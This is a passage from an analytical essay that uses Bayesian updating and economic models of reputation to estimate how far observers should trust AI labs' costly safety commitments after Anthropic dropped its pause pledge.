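Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model is the clearest example of a lab accepting a loss to keep its word. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company forfeited the contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, traders cut their forecast of the company's value at its stock market launch from about $550 billion to $475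 billion, then restored it within a day or two. The damage turned out smaller than it first appeared, but Anthropic could not have known that when it refused. The dispute was still going on when the company dropped its pause commitment, so this case does not belong in an estimate for February 23. Neither does OpenAI's partial halt, which came in August 2026.

The main count excludes two other kinds of case. The first is the weakened pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, because the index does not date them or show that any had come due. The second is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to superalignment, its research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. OpenAI probably broke this promise, but Fortune's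 sources were unnamed, so the estimate below can be run with and without this case.

### From a count to an estimate

Before looking at the table, suppose the observer treats labs as if she had already seen them keep two costly promises and break two. This puts her at 50 percent and lets a handful of real cases move her. If she then adds *k* kept promises and *b* broken ones, her estimate that a lab will keep the next one is:

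(2 + *k*) / (4 + *k* + *b*)

Statisticians call this a beta-binomial estimate. The beta distribution describes her uncertainty about the true rate at which labs keep costly promises, and the binomial distribution describes how many of a given number they would keep at that rate. The beta distribution here has parameters 2 + *k* and 2 + *b*, and the formula gives its mean. If the assumptions are right, the distribution also gives a range that contains the true rate with 90 percent probability.

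Before February 2026 the table has one kept promise and four broken ones, so the estimate is 3/9, or 33 percent.

| Cases counted | Kept | Broken | Estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 14–86% |
| Main count, before February 2026 | 1 | 4 | 33% | 11–60% |
| Military bans as four cases | 1 | 7 | 25% | 8–47% |
| OpenAI's computing pledge added | 1 | 5 | 30% | 10–55% |
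| Late or missing reports left out | 1 | 1 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Main count plus the Pentagon refusal | 2 | 4 | 40% | 17–66% |

The range of 11 to 60 percent covers both a lab that rarely keeps a promise that is hard to keep and one that usually does. The observer has five cases and would need around 55 to narrow the range to about ten points either side of 33 percent. Counting the ASL-3 case as half kept and half broken lowers the estimate to 28 percent. Her starting assumption matters about as much as the evidence. If she had started with an assumption equivalent to four kept promises and one broken, her estimate after the same five cases would be 50 percent.

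The calculation also shows why the observer should exclude promises that are easy to keep. If she added twenty of the easy ones that Wang and colleagues credited, such as watermarking by companies with nothing to watermark, her estimate would rise from 33 percent to 79 percent, even though she would have learned nothing new about what labs do under pressure.

Pooling the labs assumes that they resemble one another. Anthropic's own record before the reversal consists of one kept promise and its share in the abandoned military bans. That gives an estimate of 50 percent with a range of 19 to 81, which is hardly more informative than no record at all. An observer could reasonably start Anthropic somewhat above the industry figure because of ASL-3, but a much higher estimate would need evidence beyond its record of tested promises.

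The form of Bayes' rule given earlier uses the odds that a lab is steady, but the count gives the rate at which labs keep promises. To get the odds from the rate, she has to assume how often each type of lab keeps its promises. Suppose a steady lab keeps 80 percent of costly promises and an opportunistic one keeps 10 percent. If a third of labs are steady, labs overall keep 33 percent of these promises (one third of 80 percent plus two thirds of 10 percent). On those assumptions, the main count corresponds to prior odds of 1 to 2 that a lab is steady.

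### Forecasts made before the reversal

Some people recorded their expectations in a prediction market, which Oliver Habryka opened in October 2023 after an argument with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Traders bet play money on whether the security commitments then in the RSP would make the company pause scaling for at least a month, and the price can be read as a probability. It was 21 percent in a February 2025 copy of *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments cause them to pause scaling?* and 11 percent in a copy from October 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it fell to about zero after the reversal.

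These prices are roughly the probability that Anthropic would need to pause multiplied by the probability that it would then do so. Only the second probability measures the commitment's credibility. The February 2025 price of 21 percent implied a credibility of 42 percent if traders saw an even chance that a pause would be required, and 21 percent if they were sure it would be. The October price of 11 percent fits the main count's estimate of 33 percent if traders saw a one-in-three chance that a pause would ever be required.

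The market's rules also make its estimate harder to interpret. Habryka said he would normally resolve it as "No" if Anthropic replaced the commitments with ones that were not strictly stronger, so the estimate included the risk of amendment as well as open breach. That is useful here because Anthropic did amend the commitments. But a token pause of a month would have counted as "Yes", and one commenter gave only about a 5 percent chance to a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems. The training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 would presumably not count, because the 2023 commitments were no longer in force. The market had only a few dozen participants and no real money at stake, so it is best treated as one more opinion.

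Habryka's own warning was more specific, predicting that Anthropic would change its security requirement before having to meet it. Habryka deserves more credit for this than for a general prediction that labs will disappoint, because more outcomes would have proved it wrong. Anthropic might have met the requirement, paused, or openly broken the rule without changing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs, reacted to the reversal by asking people to "not always be surprised in the same direction". The request makes statistical sense because a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes too hopeful and sometimes too gloomy. Someone who is always disappointed should therefore lower her starting estimate before the next promise comes due. Suppose an observer had given each of the five promises in the main count a 60 percent chance of being kept. She would have expected three to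 be kept, but only one was. If the true rate were 60 percent, one or none would be kept about 9 percent of the time. That gives her some reason to think she was too optimistic, but five cases are too few to be sure.

Yudkowsky went further, saying that as far as he could recall, AI companies had broken every expensive safety promise when the time came to keep it, with one exception from DeepMind's early history. The table does not support a claim that strong. Anthropic gave up the Pentagon contract and activated ASL-3, though Yudkowsky might deny that ASL-3 was expensive enough to count. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic had broken its promise, but he gave the company credit for confronting the Pentagon. He saw more hope in a lab taking a stand now than in one saying it would do so later.

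Yudkowsky's record is also hard to score. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wanted to give him credit for calling the policy empty, and asked where he had said so in advance. To earn credit, a forecast needs a date, a probability and a clear statement of what would prove it wrong. Forecasters who predict that a lab will break its word must also lose credit when the lab keeps it, or they could predict failure every time without penalty.

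The observer can then use the scores to decide whose judgement to rely on. Suppose a cynic had publicly given a 90 percent chance that Anthropic would withdraw its pause commitment by early 2026, and an optimist had given 30 percent. The cynic gave the withdrawal three times the probability that the optimist did, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now give the cynic three times as much weight. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, the ratio would have been seven to one in the optimist's favour, a larger shift because the cynic's forecast was more confident.

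## Calculating how far one reversal should lower confidence

Suppose an observer believes that steady labs reverse 15 percent of their costly promises and opportunistic labs reverse 60 percent. A reversal then has a likelihood ratio of 15/60, or 1/4. If she was 70 percent sure that a particular lab was steady, her odds were 7 to 3. The reversal cuts them to 7 to 12, a probability of 37 percent.

Her forecast that the lab will keep its next costly promise falls much less than her belief that the lab is steady. It drops from about 72 percent (70 percent of 85 plus 30 percent of 40) to 57 percent (37 percent of 85 plus 63 percent of 40). A second reversal would lower her belief that the lab is steady to 13 percent and her forecast to 46 percent.

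These rates are invented. The observer's 72 percent is above the whole range that the main count gave for AI labs, so she is more trusting than the record warrants. She represents someone who believed Anthropic before February 2026 and wants to know how much less to believe it now.

Economists explained in the 1980s why an opportunist, like the lab that keeps four costly promises in ten, might behave well. The steady lab here breaks some promises, but the steady type in their models never does, so in those models a single lapse destroys a reputation. Later work showed that this result depends heavily on perfect observation and on types that never change.

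### Why an opportunist behaves well at first

The standard example is a chain store with a monopoly in several towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it earns nothing and the chain earns more than 1. If the rival enters and the chain shares the market, the rival earns 1/2 and the chain earns nothing. If the rival enters and the chain starts a price war, the chain loses 1 and the rival loses 1/2.

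The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the chain's payoffs, it can't frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few, although that seems the obvious strategy. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The rival in the second-last town can work this out. It knows a price war there could not affect the last town, so it expects the chain to share and enters too. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so no rival believes the chain's threat to fight.

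Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a very small doubt among rivals is enough to restore a chain store's reason to fight them. If rivals see some chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share the market, then even a weak chain has a reason to fight. A strong chain would fight, so fighting keeps rivals unsure which kind they face. For labs, the strong chain corresponds to the steady type, the weak chain to the opportunist, and fighting to the costly promise.

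Suppose the rivals initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the chain is strong. While more than four towns remain, even a weak chain would certainly fight, since a price war costs 1 and giving in would invite every later rival to enter. The rivals know this and stay out, so they learn nothing about the chain. With four towns left, a weak chain would fight 78 percent of the time, which is still enough to keep the rival out.

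With three towns left, a weak chain would fight only a third of the time. The rival expects a price war with a probability of 40 percent (10 percent from a strong chain plus a third of 90 percent from a weak one), so it enters. If the chain fights, the probability that it is strong rises to 10/40, or 25 percent. In the last town a weak chain always shares the market. When more towns remain, a smaller chance that the chain is strong is enough to keep rivals out, and with more than ten left, one in a thousand is enough.

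Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by making rivals uncertain about something different. In their model, the firm loses money on every price war, but rivals can't quite rule out that it follows a simple rule such as "always fight". Any firm that would fight with a few markets left to protect would also fight with more left, because the price war costs the same and the reputation protects more markets.

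This means that an opportunistic lab keeps burdensome promises for as long as it expects to need people's trust, so a good record from its early years is weak evidence that it is trustworthy. Its good behaviour may stop when it expects that need to end soon, and a lab whose leaders expect the next few years to decide the AI race may think it is already close to that point. Outsiders can't tell how much longer the lab expects to need trust. The flat 40 percent in the example is best read as an average over the early and late years.

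A weak chain's imitation of a strong one ends the first time it shares the market, because a strong chain never shares. The likelihood ratio is zero, so the odds that the chain is strong fall to zero, whatever they were before. Kreps and Wilson assumed that rivals then ignore any later price war. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the exposed firm never fights again, because a price war would lose money without changing anyone's mind.

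Kreps and Wilson also report Milgrom's observation that a chain may keep fighting even if every rival knows it is weak, as long as each rival is unsure whether the others know. A public announcement removes that uncertainty. When Anthropic announced that it was dropping the pause, people who had never believed the commitment learned little about the company, but they learned that everyone else now had the same information.

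### The same imitation in central banks

*Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) applied the chain-store model to inflation. In it, the public has to work out from a new government's conduct whether it means what it says. *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) then solved a version with two kinds of policymaker: one who has bound himself to zero inflation and always delivers it, and one who cannot bind himself and would like to surprise the public with inflation, because the surprise raises output for a while.

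Barro's uncommitted policymaker can gain once from surprise inflation, but the public then expects high inflation, which leaves him worse off in every later year. In the simplest version of the model, the one-time gain equals the extra loss in each later year. With a long term ahead, he therefore imitates the committed type unless he discounts next year's losses by half or more. Towards the end of his term he begins to choose at random whether to inflate, and in his last year he always inflates.

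While he randomises, Bayes' rule gives the public's belief after each year of zero inflation:

new belief = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*)

Here *a* is the old belief that he is committed, and *p* is the probability that an uncommitted policymaker would have kept inflation at zero that year. Barro's formulas give these figures for the last three years if the policymaker doesn't discount the future at all:

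| Year | Belief that he is committed | Chance that an uncommitted one keeps inflation at zero | Overall chance of high inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 12.5% | 43% | 50% |
| Second from last | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Last | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The public's belief that the policymaker is committed quadruples, but its forecast of what he will do doesn't improve. Each year of good behaviour makes it more likely that he is committed, but it also brings an impostor closer to the point where he stops pretending, and the two effects cancel. Barro found this puzzling, and the result held approximately when he tried a more complicated cost function. It is a good reason to keep a belief about whether a lab is committed separate from a forecast of what the lab will do.

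### Allowing for honest lapses and poor visibility

If the observer in the example had thought that steady labs keep every costly promise, one reversal would have proved to her that the lab was opportunistic. Her forecast would have dropped to 40 percent, and possibly further because a lab exposed as opportunistic has no reputation left to protect and so has less reason to keep its promises.

Her 15 percent allowance for lapses by steady labs prevents this. A lab that usually keeps its word may still have written a promise badly, which is how Holden Karnofsky explained the old pause commitment, or keeping the promise may require a sacrifice that almost nobody would make. An opportunistic lab would also still have some reputation to protect, since she thinks there is a 37 percent chance that the lab is steady. If she suspects that it will care less about its reputation after the reversal,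 she can lower the rate at which she expects an opportunistic lab to keep future promises. Cutting that rate to 20 percent would lower her forecast from 57 to 44 percent.

Observers also see a lab's conduct imperfectly. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003; final version 2004) studies a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived partners. The partners see only signals of her actions, such as good or bad results. Good behaviour makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a single bad result doesn't prove that she behaved badly, and the likelihood ratio is never zero.

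This makes reputations safer at first. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1992 that a sufficiently patient player can expect, at the start, to do almost as well as if she could publicly bind herself. But Cripps and colleagues proved that her reputation can't last forever unless it is for something she would do anyway. If her partners were sure that she always behaved well, they would blame a bad signal on bad luck. Misbehaving then wouldn't hurt her reputation, so she would have no reason to behave. She must therefore cheat some of the time. Each lapse barely affects what her partners believe, but over a long enough run they learn her type from the signals.

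Labs produce many weak signals, such as the small changes Zhu found in their frameworks. Suppose an observer who is 70 percent sure that a lab is steady finds ten small weakenings, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Each lowers her confidence by less than three percentage points, but if the ten decisions were independent, together they lower it to 45 percent. She would therefore be wrong to dismiss each one as trivial. She would also have to count small strengthenings in the lab's favor.

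A lab's type can also change. *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models a government that can either collect a moderate tax or confiscate everything its people produce. A trustworthy government never confiscates, while an opportunistic one may. In every period, there is a small chance that the government has switched types without anyone seeing it. After a confiscation, people know that the government was opportunistic, but it may have changed since, so their belief that it is trustworthy falls to that small chance rather than to zero.

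Because a government can change without people seeing it, an opportunistic one behaves unpredictably for a while after a betrayal. If people expected it to confiscate every time, it could convince them that it was trustworthy by holding back just once, but if they expected it never to confiscate, doing so would not harm its reputation any further. People's trust returns a little with each period that passes without another betrayal.

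Suppose a trustworthy government and an opportunistic one each have a 2 percent chance of turning into the other in any period, and people are willing to produce if the risk of confiscation is at most 50 percent. By Phelan's formula, their belief that the government is trustworthy starts at 2 percent after a confiscation and rises to 6, 13, 27 and then 55 percent over four periods without one. Only some people produce during the recovery, and their share grows each period. Once everyone produces, a government that is still opportunistic confiscates immediately. The recovery takes longer if governments change type less often.

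A lab's disposition could change when founders leave, when outside shareholders gain power, or when different people take over its policies. Karnofsky, for instance, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitment that he later helped to remove. If a lab has a 10 percent chance each year of switching type in either direction, the observer's 37 percent belief rises to 46 percent over five years without any news. The same switching rate also lowers a 95 percent belief in a lab with an excellent record to 65 percent over those five years.

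### How the answer depends on the inputs

The table shows how far a single reversal should lower confidence under different assumptions. The last row uses the rates converted earlier from the main count.

| Observer's assumption | Keeping rates, steady / opportunistic | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the lab is steady | Forecast for the next costly promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 85% / 40% | 1/4 | 70% → 37% | 72% → 57% |
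| Very trusting start | 85% / 40% | 1/4 | 95% → 83% | 83% → 77% |
| Sceptical start | 85% / 40% | 1/4 | 20% → 6% | 49% → 43% |
| Steady labs lapse less | 95% / 40% | 1/12 | 70% → 16% | 79% → 49% |
| Opportunists seldom behave | 85% / 10% | 1/6 | 70% → 28% | 63% → 31% |
| Opportunists usually behave | 85% / 70% | 1/2 | 70% → 54% | 81% → 78% |
| Start from the main count | 80% / 10% | 2/9 | 33% → 10% | 33% → 17% |

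People who start with high or low confidence in a lab change their forecasts least. An observer who is 95 percent sure that a lab is steady will usually be right to treat the reversal as the kind of lapse that steady labs have 15 percent of the time. One who starts at 20 percent already expected the lab to break its word about half the time, and she has little confidence to lose. Someone in between is less sure about the lab, so she learns more from the reversal. With a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the largest drop is from two-thirds sure that the lab is steady to one-third sure.

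However many promises a lab breaks, the forecast can't fall below the rate at which opportunistic labs keep their promises, which is 40 percent in the main example. Lowering that rate to 10 percent more than doubles the drop in the forecast after one reversal.

The last row starts from the counting method but gives a much larger drop, to 17 percent. Adding one more broken promise to the main count would lower the estimate only from 33 to 30 percent. The results differ because the count treats all labs as alike, which makes a single reversal weak evidence about any of them, while the calculation by type assumes that labs differ sharply, which makes it strong evidence about the lab responsible. Few people know how much labs differ, so an observer could reasonably choose an estimate between 17 and 30 percent.

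How a lab reverses a commitment also matters. Suppose steady labs announce 60 percent of their reversals openly, while opportunistic labs announce only 30 percent of theirs. The probability of an open reversal is then 9 percent for a steady lab (60 percent of 15) and 18 percent for an opportunistic one (30 percent of 60). The ratio is 1/2, so the forecast falls from 72 to 64 percent. For a concealed reversal that later comes to light, the ratio is 1/7 and the forecast falls to 51 percent. These rates are also guesses, but they quantify the credit that Mowshowitz gave Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its promise. He still thought the company had to bear the consequences of breaking it.

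### What "worthless" and "unchanged" would require

Some of the outsiders whom Mowshowitz described concluded from the reversal that a lab's safety commitments are worthless. An observer starting from the example would need far more extreme rates to reach that conclusion. If steady labs kept 99 percent of costly promises and opportunistic labs kept 2 percent, a single reversal would lower her forecast from 70 percent to 4 percent. But she would have to believe that steady labs almost never lapse, even when a promise was badly designed, and that opportunistic labs hardly ever imitate them. The chain-store and inflation models all give reasons to doubt that an opportunist would keep so few promises from the start.

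Saying that a lab's word is *now* worthless implies that it was worth something before. Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this implication by saying that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy. His confidence in the policy was already so low that he had almost nothing to revise.

A more defensible version of the complaint is that a promise adds nothing if an opportunistic lab would have paused just as often without it, even if that was in 40 percent of cases. Mowshowitz's own view was close to this. He thought Anthropic's new commitments counted for something, but he regarded them as statements of intent and expected the company to do whatever it judged best at the time.

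The opposite reaction, that nothing has changed, is reasonable only for someone who was already almost certain about the lab, or who thinks that steady and opportunistic labs would have reversed almost equally often. An observer who is 99 percent sure that a lab is steady lowers her forecast by about one point. If she is only 70 percent sure, but believes that steady labs keep 85 percent of such promises and opportunistic labs keep 80 percent, her forecast falls by a third of a point. Anyone who defends the lab on this second ground concedes that such promises were never much help in deciding which labs to trust.

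Even a wise reversal should lower confidence, because the forecast is about whether the lab will do what it said. Oliver Habryka, in remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held to account for the broken promise. A lab that breaks promises whenever it has a good reason may be admirable, but people who need to rely on its promises should still expect it to break some.

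### Common errors

A reversal should lower the forecast that a lab will keep a promise by less than it lowers the belief that the lab is steady, because opportunistic labs keep some promises and steady labs break some. The drop in the forecast equals the drop in belief multiplied by the gap between the two types' keeping rates. In the main example, belief falls by 33 percentage points and the gap is 45 points, so the forecast falls by about 15 points. The easiest mistake is to subtract all 33 points from the forecast of 72 percent, which gives about 38 percent, lower than the forecast for a lab known to be opportunistic.

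The same likelihood ratio can also produce only a tiny change in the forecast. If steady labs kept 97.5 percent of their promises and opportunistic labs kept 90 percent, a reversal would still have a ratio of 1/4, and belief that the lab is steady would again fall from 70 to 37 percent. But the forecast that it will keep its next promise would fall only from 95 to 93 percent.

The type matters more to people who need a lab to keep its word repeatedly. For an engineer whose career plans depend on a lab keeping five hard-to-keep promises in a row, one reversal lowers the chance that it keeps them all from 31 to 17 percent. A customer who depends only on the next promise can use the simple forecast.

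Counting one event twice causes a larger error. Most mainstream outlets covered Anthropic's February announcement, and Mowshowitz noted that nearly all of them described it as abandoning or walking back core safety promises. Someone who lowered her belief after each of two articles would end at 13 percent when she should be at 37. A second report is useful if there is doubt that the event happened, but Anthropic had published the change itself.

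A similar mistake is to count every sentence the company removed in February as a separate reversal. The removals came from one decision, so they are one event, though a bigger rewrite may deserve a lower ratio than a small one.

Earlier reversals count separately if they really were reversals. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post, points out that in March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Defining a safety level requires much less sacrifice than stopping a training run, so this reversal should have a ratio closer to one.

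Anthropic's older assurance that it would not push forward the frontier of AI is harder to judge. Mowshowitz had understood it as a promise and complained that people had made major life decisions because of it, but he conceded that the company may never have strictly promised it. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that Anthropic made the promise, and that any lab would have pushed ahead without one. The probability that the lab would push ahead is then 57.5 percent if it is steady (half of 15 plus half of 100) and 80 percent if it is opportunistic (half of 60 plus half of 100). The ratio is 0.72, so her belief that the lab is steady falls from 70 to 63 percent. Updating again on the loss of the pause commitment would lower that belief to 30 percent and her forecast to 53 percent. If her initial 70 percent already reflected disappointment over the frontier, she should skip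 the first update.

Choosing the ratio after seeing the event is harder to detect, because the arithmetic can still be correct. An observer who is angry with a lab can easily persuade herself that no steady lab would have done the same, and an employee who owns shares in it can decide that any lab would have. It helps to write down the keeping rates before a promise falls due. The observer can then check what her forecast would have been if the lab had kept the promise, which in the main example is 77 percent. Her two possible forecasts, 77 percent after a kept promise and 57 percent after a broken one, average to the 72 percent she started with when weighted by how likely each outcome was. Someone whose forecast would fall 30 points after a broken promise but not rise after a kept one has either made a mistake or had decided against the lab in advance.

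Private forecasts don't much help people who didn't hear them decide how far to lower their confidence. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, one person recalled hearing Yudkowsky make such predictions to Anthropic staff at a 2024 event. Another replied that if he had made them only there, most people could not update much on them.

Learning more about what the lab did can still justify changing the ratio. Researchers at GovAI described their first reaction to Anthropic's new policy as "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They reconsidered after looking into it further, and stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. To guard against favouritism, an observer can ask what ratio she would have assigned to the same facts about a lab she dislikes.

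In April 2026, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". He didn't say how long an extended period was, so people could disagree about whether a pause of a few weeks would count.

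## Allowing for the pressure the lab was under

Sorting labs into steady and opportunistic gives each type a single rate for keeping hard promises, however hard they are to keep. But plenty of labs would hold back a launch for two weeks to finish a safety report and still refuse to halt training for a year, though both are hard. To forecast whether a lab will keep a particular promise, an observer needs to estimate the *pressure* it will face, meaning how much it will have to give up at that moment to keep its word, and its *breaking point*, the level of pressure at which it stops keeping it.

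### From two types to a breaking point

Suppose she rates pressure from 1 to 10 and assumes that every lab breaks its promises at 10. A lab keeps a promise at pressure 4, so its breaking point lies between 5 and 10. She has no reason to think any of those six values is more likely than the others, so she gives each a probability of 1/6. The lab then breaks a promise at pressure 7. It would have kept that promise if its breaking point were 8, 9 or 10, so only 5, 6 and 7 remain, each with a probability of 1/3.

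The lab will keep a promise at pressure 5 if its breaking point is 6 or higher. Five of the original six values met that condition and two of the remaining three do, so the chance that it keeps the promise falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The last column of the table shows what she would have concluded if the lab had given way at pressure 9 instead.

| Pressure on the next promise | Chance of holding, before the failure | After a failure at 7 | After a failure at 9 |
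|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or below | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| 5 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 9 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

Her trust in promises at pressure 4 or below doesn't change, because the lab has already kept a promise at 4. A failure at 9 would have lowered her trust much less than one at 7, since it rules out only a breaking point of 10. A failure at 5 would have been the worst, because she could then expect the lab to break any promise above pressure 4.

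A zero chance of holding at pressure 7 is too harsh for real cases, where pressure is a matter of judgement. If the failure she rated 7 was equally likely to have happened at 6, 7 or 8, the lab still has a 1/9 chance of holding at 7. Its chances of holding at 5 and 6 stay at 2/3 and 1/3.

Whether a lab keeps a promise depends on the pressure it faces when the promise falls due. A lab may make a promise in a quiet year, when keeping it would mean withstanding pressure 4, and face pressure 6 by the time it has to deliver. A promise that looked certain to be kept then has only a 1/3 chance. Suppose instead that the observer expects the lab's next promise to fall due at pressure 4, 5, 6 or 7, with equal probability. After the failure, her estimate of the chance that the lab will keep this promise falls from 75 to 50 percent. If a faster race raises all four levels by two, the same failure lowers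 her estimate from 42 to 8 percent.

Ruben Bloom, a critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, had predicted years earlier that competitive pressure would wear down the labs' commitments, perhaps all of them. Holden Karnofsky's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* suggests how much pressure Anthropic's pause commitment was about to face. The company's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be secure against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, "potentially for years", or restricting the models tightly enough to have a similar effect.

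### When keeping one promise makes the next one harder

Keeping a promise can hurt credibility as well as help it, as Drazen and Masson (1994) showed in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*. Earlier models focused on the policymaker's type, so each tough decision made the public more confident that he was tough. Drazen and Masson added the state of the economy, because even a tough policymaker may abandon an announced policy if conditions get bad enough.

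In their model, a government has promised to hold its currency at a fixed rate against another. It keeps the promise in good times but devalues if unemployment passes a critical level. Refusing to devalue in a slump keeps unemployment high, and high unemployment tends to last. A government that defends its currency this year therefore starts next year closer to the point where it will devalue. The public learns that the government is tougher than people thought, but also that it is in a worse position. If unemployment is persistent enough, the second lesson outweighs the first, and people believe the promise less after the government has kept it.

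Drazen and Masson tested this on France, which had tied the franc to the German mark. Investors who feared a devaluation wanted higher interest for holding francs, so the gap between French and German interest rates reflected that fear. The data supported the prediction.

A lab that pauses and falls behind could be in the same position. Suppose the lab in the table had paused at pressure 7 instead of giving way. Its breaking point would then have to be 8, 9 or 10. The observer had given it an even chance of pausing at pressure 7, and she could now count on it to do so again. But if rivals used the first pause to pull ahead and the lab next had to decide at pressure 9, it would pause only if its breaking point were 10, a chance of 1/3. She would think better of the lab but have less reason to expect another pause. If the pressure had risen only to 8, the chance would be 2/3, which is still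 better than the even chance she started with.

Whether pressure rises that much depends on how the pause affects the lab. Customers and recruits who leave may not come back. But a lab that finishes its safeguards during the pause won't have to build them again, so the next pause might be easier. The harmful case is most likely for a lab that observers already know well, because they learn little from watching it keep its word, but the pause still adds pressure.

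### Defaults that lenders forgive

Pressure sometimes excuses a broken promise altogether. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988), Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck observed that countries usually default in recognisably bad times, usually repay part of what they owe, and can often borrow again soon afterwards. Lenders would be unlikely to lend again so soon if they took every default as proof of dishonesty.

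In Grossman and Van Huyck's explanation, both sides understood from the start that the country would not repay in full after a bad enough shock. They called this *excusable default*. Lenders needn't punish it because they have already charged for it. Suppose they want to get back 105 on average for every 100 they lend, and that one year in ten a harvest failure halves what the country can repay. They will ask for about 110.50, and the extra 5.50 in good years makes up for the bad ones. A country that refuses to pay in a good year has broken the understanding. Grossman and Van Huyck called that *repudiation*, and in their model the country loses its reputation as a result.

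For this to work, lenders must be able to see the shock, and both sides must share an understanding of which shocks count as an excuse. Much of the pressure on an AI lab is visible only from inside, unlike a failed harvest, which everyone can see. It is also doubtful that Anthropic and its recruits shared such an understanding. Recruits who believed the company had bound itself expected no exceptions, and nobody compensated them for the risk of one.

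Anthropic did not invoke its written exception for reckless rivals. It can more plausibly cite its broader warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That warning gave people who had read it some notice.

### Testing Anthropic's excuse

An observer can put four questions to any lab that blames pressure:

1. Was the pressure foreseeable when the lab made the promise? If so, the lab should have allowed for it in the wording.
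2. Was it outside the lab's control?
3. Did the lab try cheaper remedies, and give up no more than the pressure required?
4. Would a steady lab have done the same?

Anthropic cited inconclusive tests, rivals that kept racing, little help from government, and security standards that it could not meet alone. Competition is a weak excuse because it was foreseeable. METR's 2023 proposal allowed for reckless rivals, and Karnofsky recalls that many people at the time criticised the idea as unrealistic because they assumed its purpose was a voluntary pause. The inconclusive tests are a better excuse, since Karnofsky concluded in hindsight that METR's early language overestimated how much the world would learn about risk from such tests.

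Rivals' training runs and the political mood in Washington were largely outside Anthropic's control. But Anthropic helps set the pace of AI development, and Mowshowitz thought it was arguably in the lead by the spring of 2026. Anthropic was also responsible for the design flaws that Karnofsky gave as his main reason for the change.

Anthropic made only partial use of milder remedies. It had sought better evidence through a large laboratory trial, and it kept its existing safeguards, so its default was partial, as most countries' defaults on debt are. But it gave up more than its excuse required. The old escape clause assumed that if a rival was already being reckless, Anthropic would add little to the danger by continuing. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is now willing to pass a threshold first, when it might add a great deal. A narrower amendment could have kept the pause for that case.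 Karnofsky accepted that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" might one day be Anthropic's best option, but he thought the company couldn't commit to it in advance because the choice depended too heavily on the evidence and politics of the moment.

Karnofsky's answer to the fourth question is that a careful lab would have done the same. He wanted the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He argued that burdensome rules with little safety benefit take staff away from more important safety work, tempt them to follow only the letter of the rules, and turn people against safety in general. He had also come to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed, and that a badly chosen one can keep a company from taking a safer course. The researcher known as davidad, who had liked voluntary slowdowns in 2024, agreed with the change and wrote that racing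 now gave most living people their best chance of a good outcome.

Critics reply that the promise was meant to hold under competition. A lab without rivals would give up far less by waiting for its safeguards, and few people would need it to promise to wait. On this view, a lab that cites competition as its excuse is like a flood insurer that refuses to pay because there has been a flood. Mowshowitz feared that labs would point to a worse rival to justify going ahead, whatever the risk.

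Karnofsky says he wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. This is probably an accurate account of his aims, but people relied on the text of Anthropic's policy, which did commit the company to pause. The critics have the stronger argument, though it settles only whether competition excuses the reversal.

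Anthropic therefore has a partial excuse. Suppose the observer from the earlier example, who was 70 percent sure that Anthropic was steady, estimates that half of steady labs would have reversed under this much pressure, along with 80 percent of opportunistic ones. The likelihood ratio is then 5/8 instead of 1/4, and her belief falls to 59 percent instead of 37. Her estimate of the chance that Anthropic will keep an ordinary but burdensome promise falls only from 72 to 67 percent.

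However, she gives the lab only a 38 percent chance of keeping another promise under equally heavy pressure, because accepting the excuse means accepting that even a steady lab gives way half the time at that level. A lab that says the pressure was irresistible gives people a reason to think well of it, but also a reason not to rely on it when the pressure returns.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

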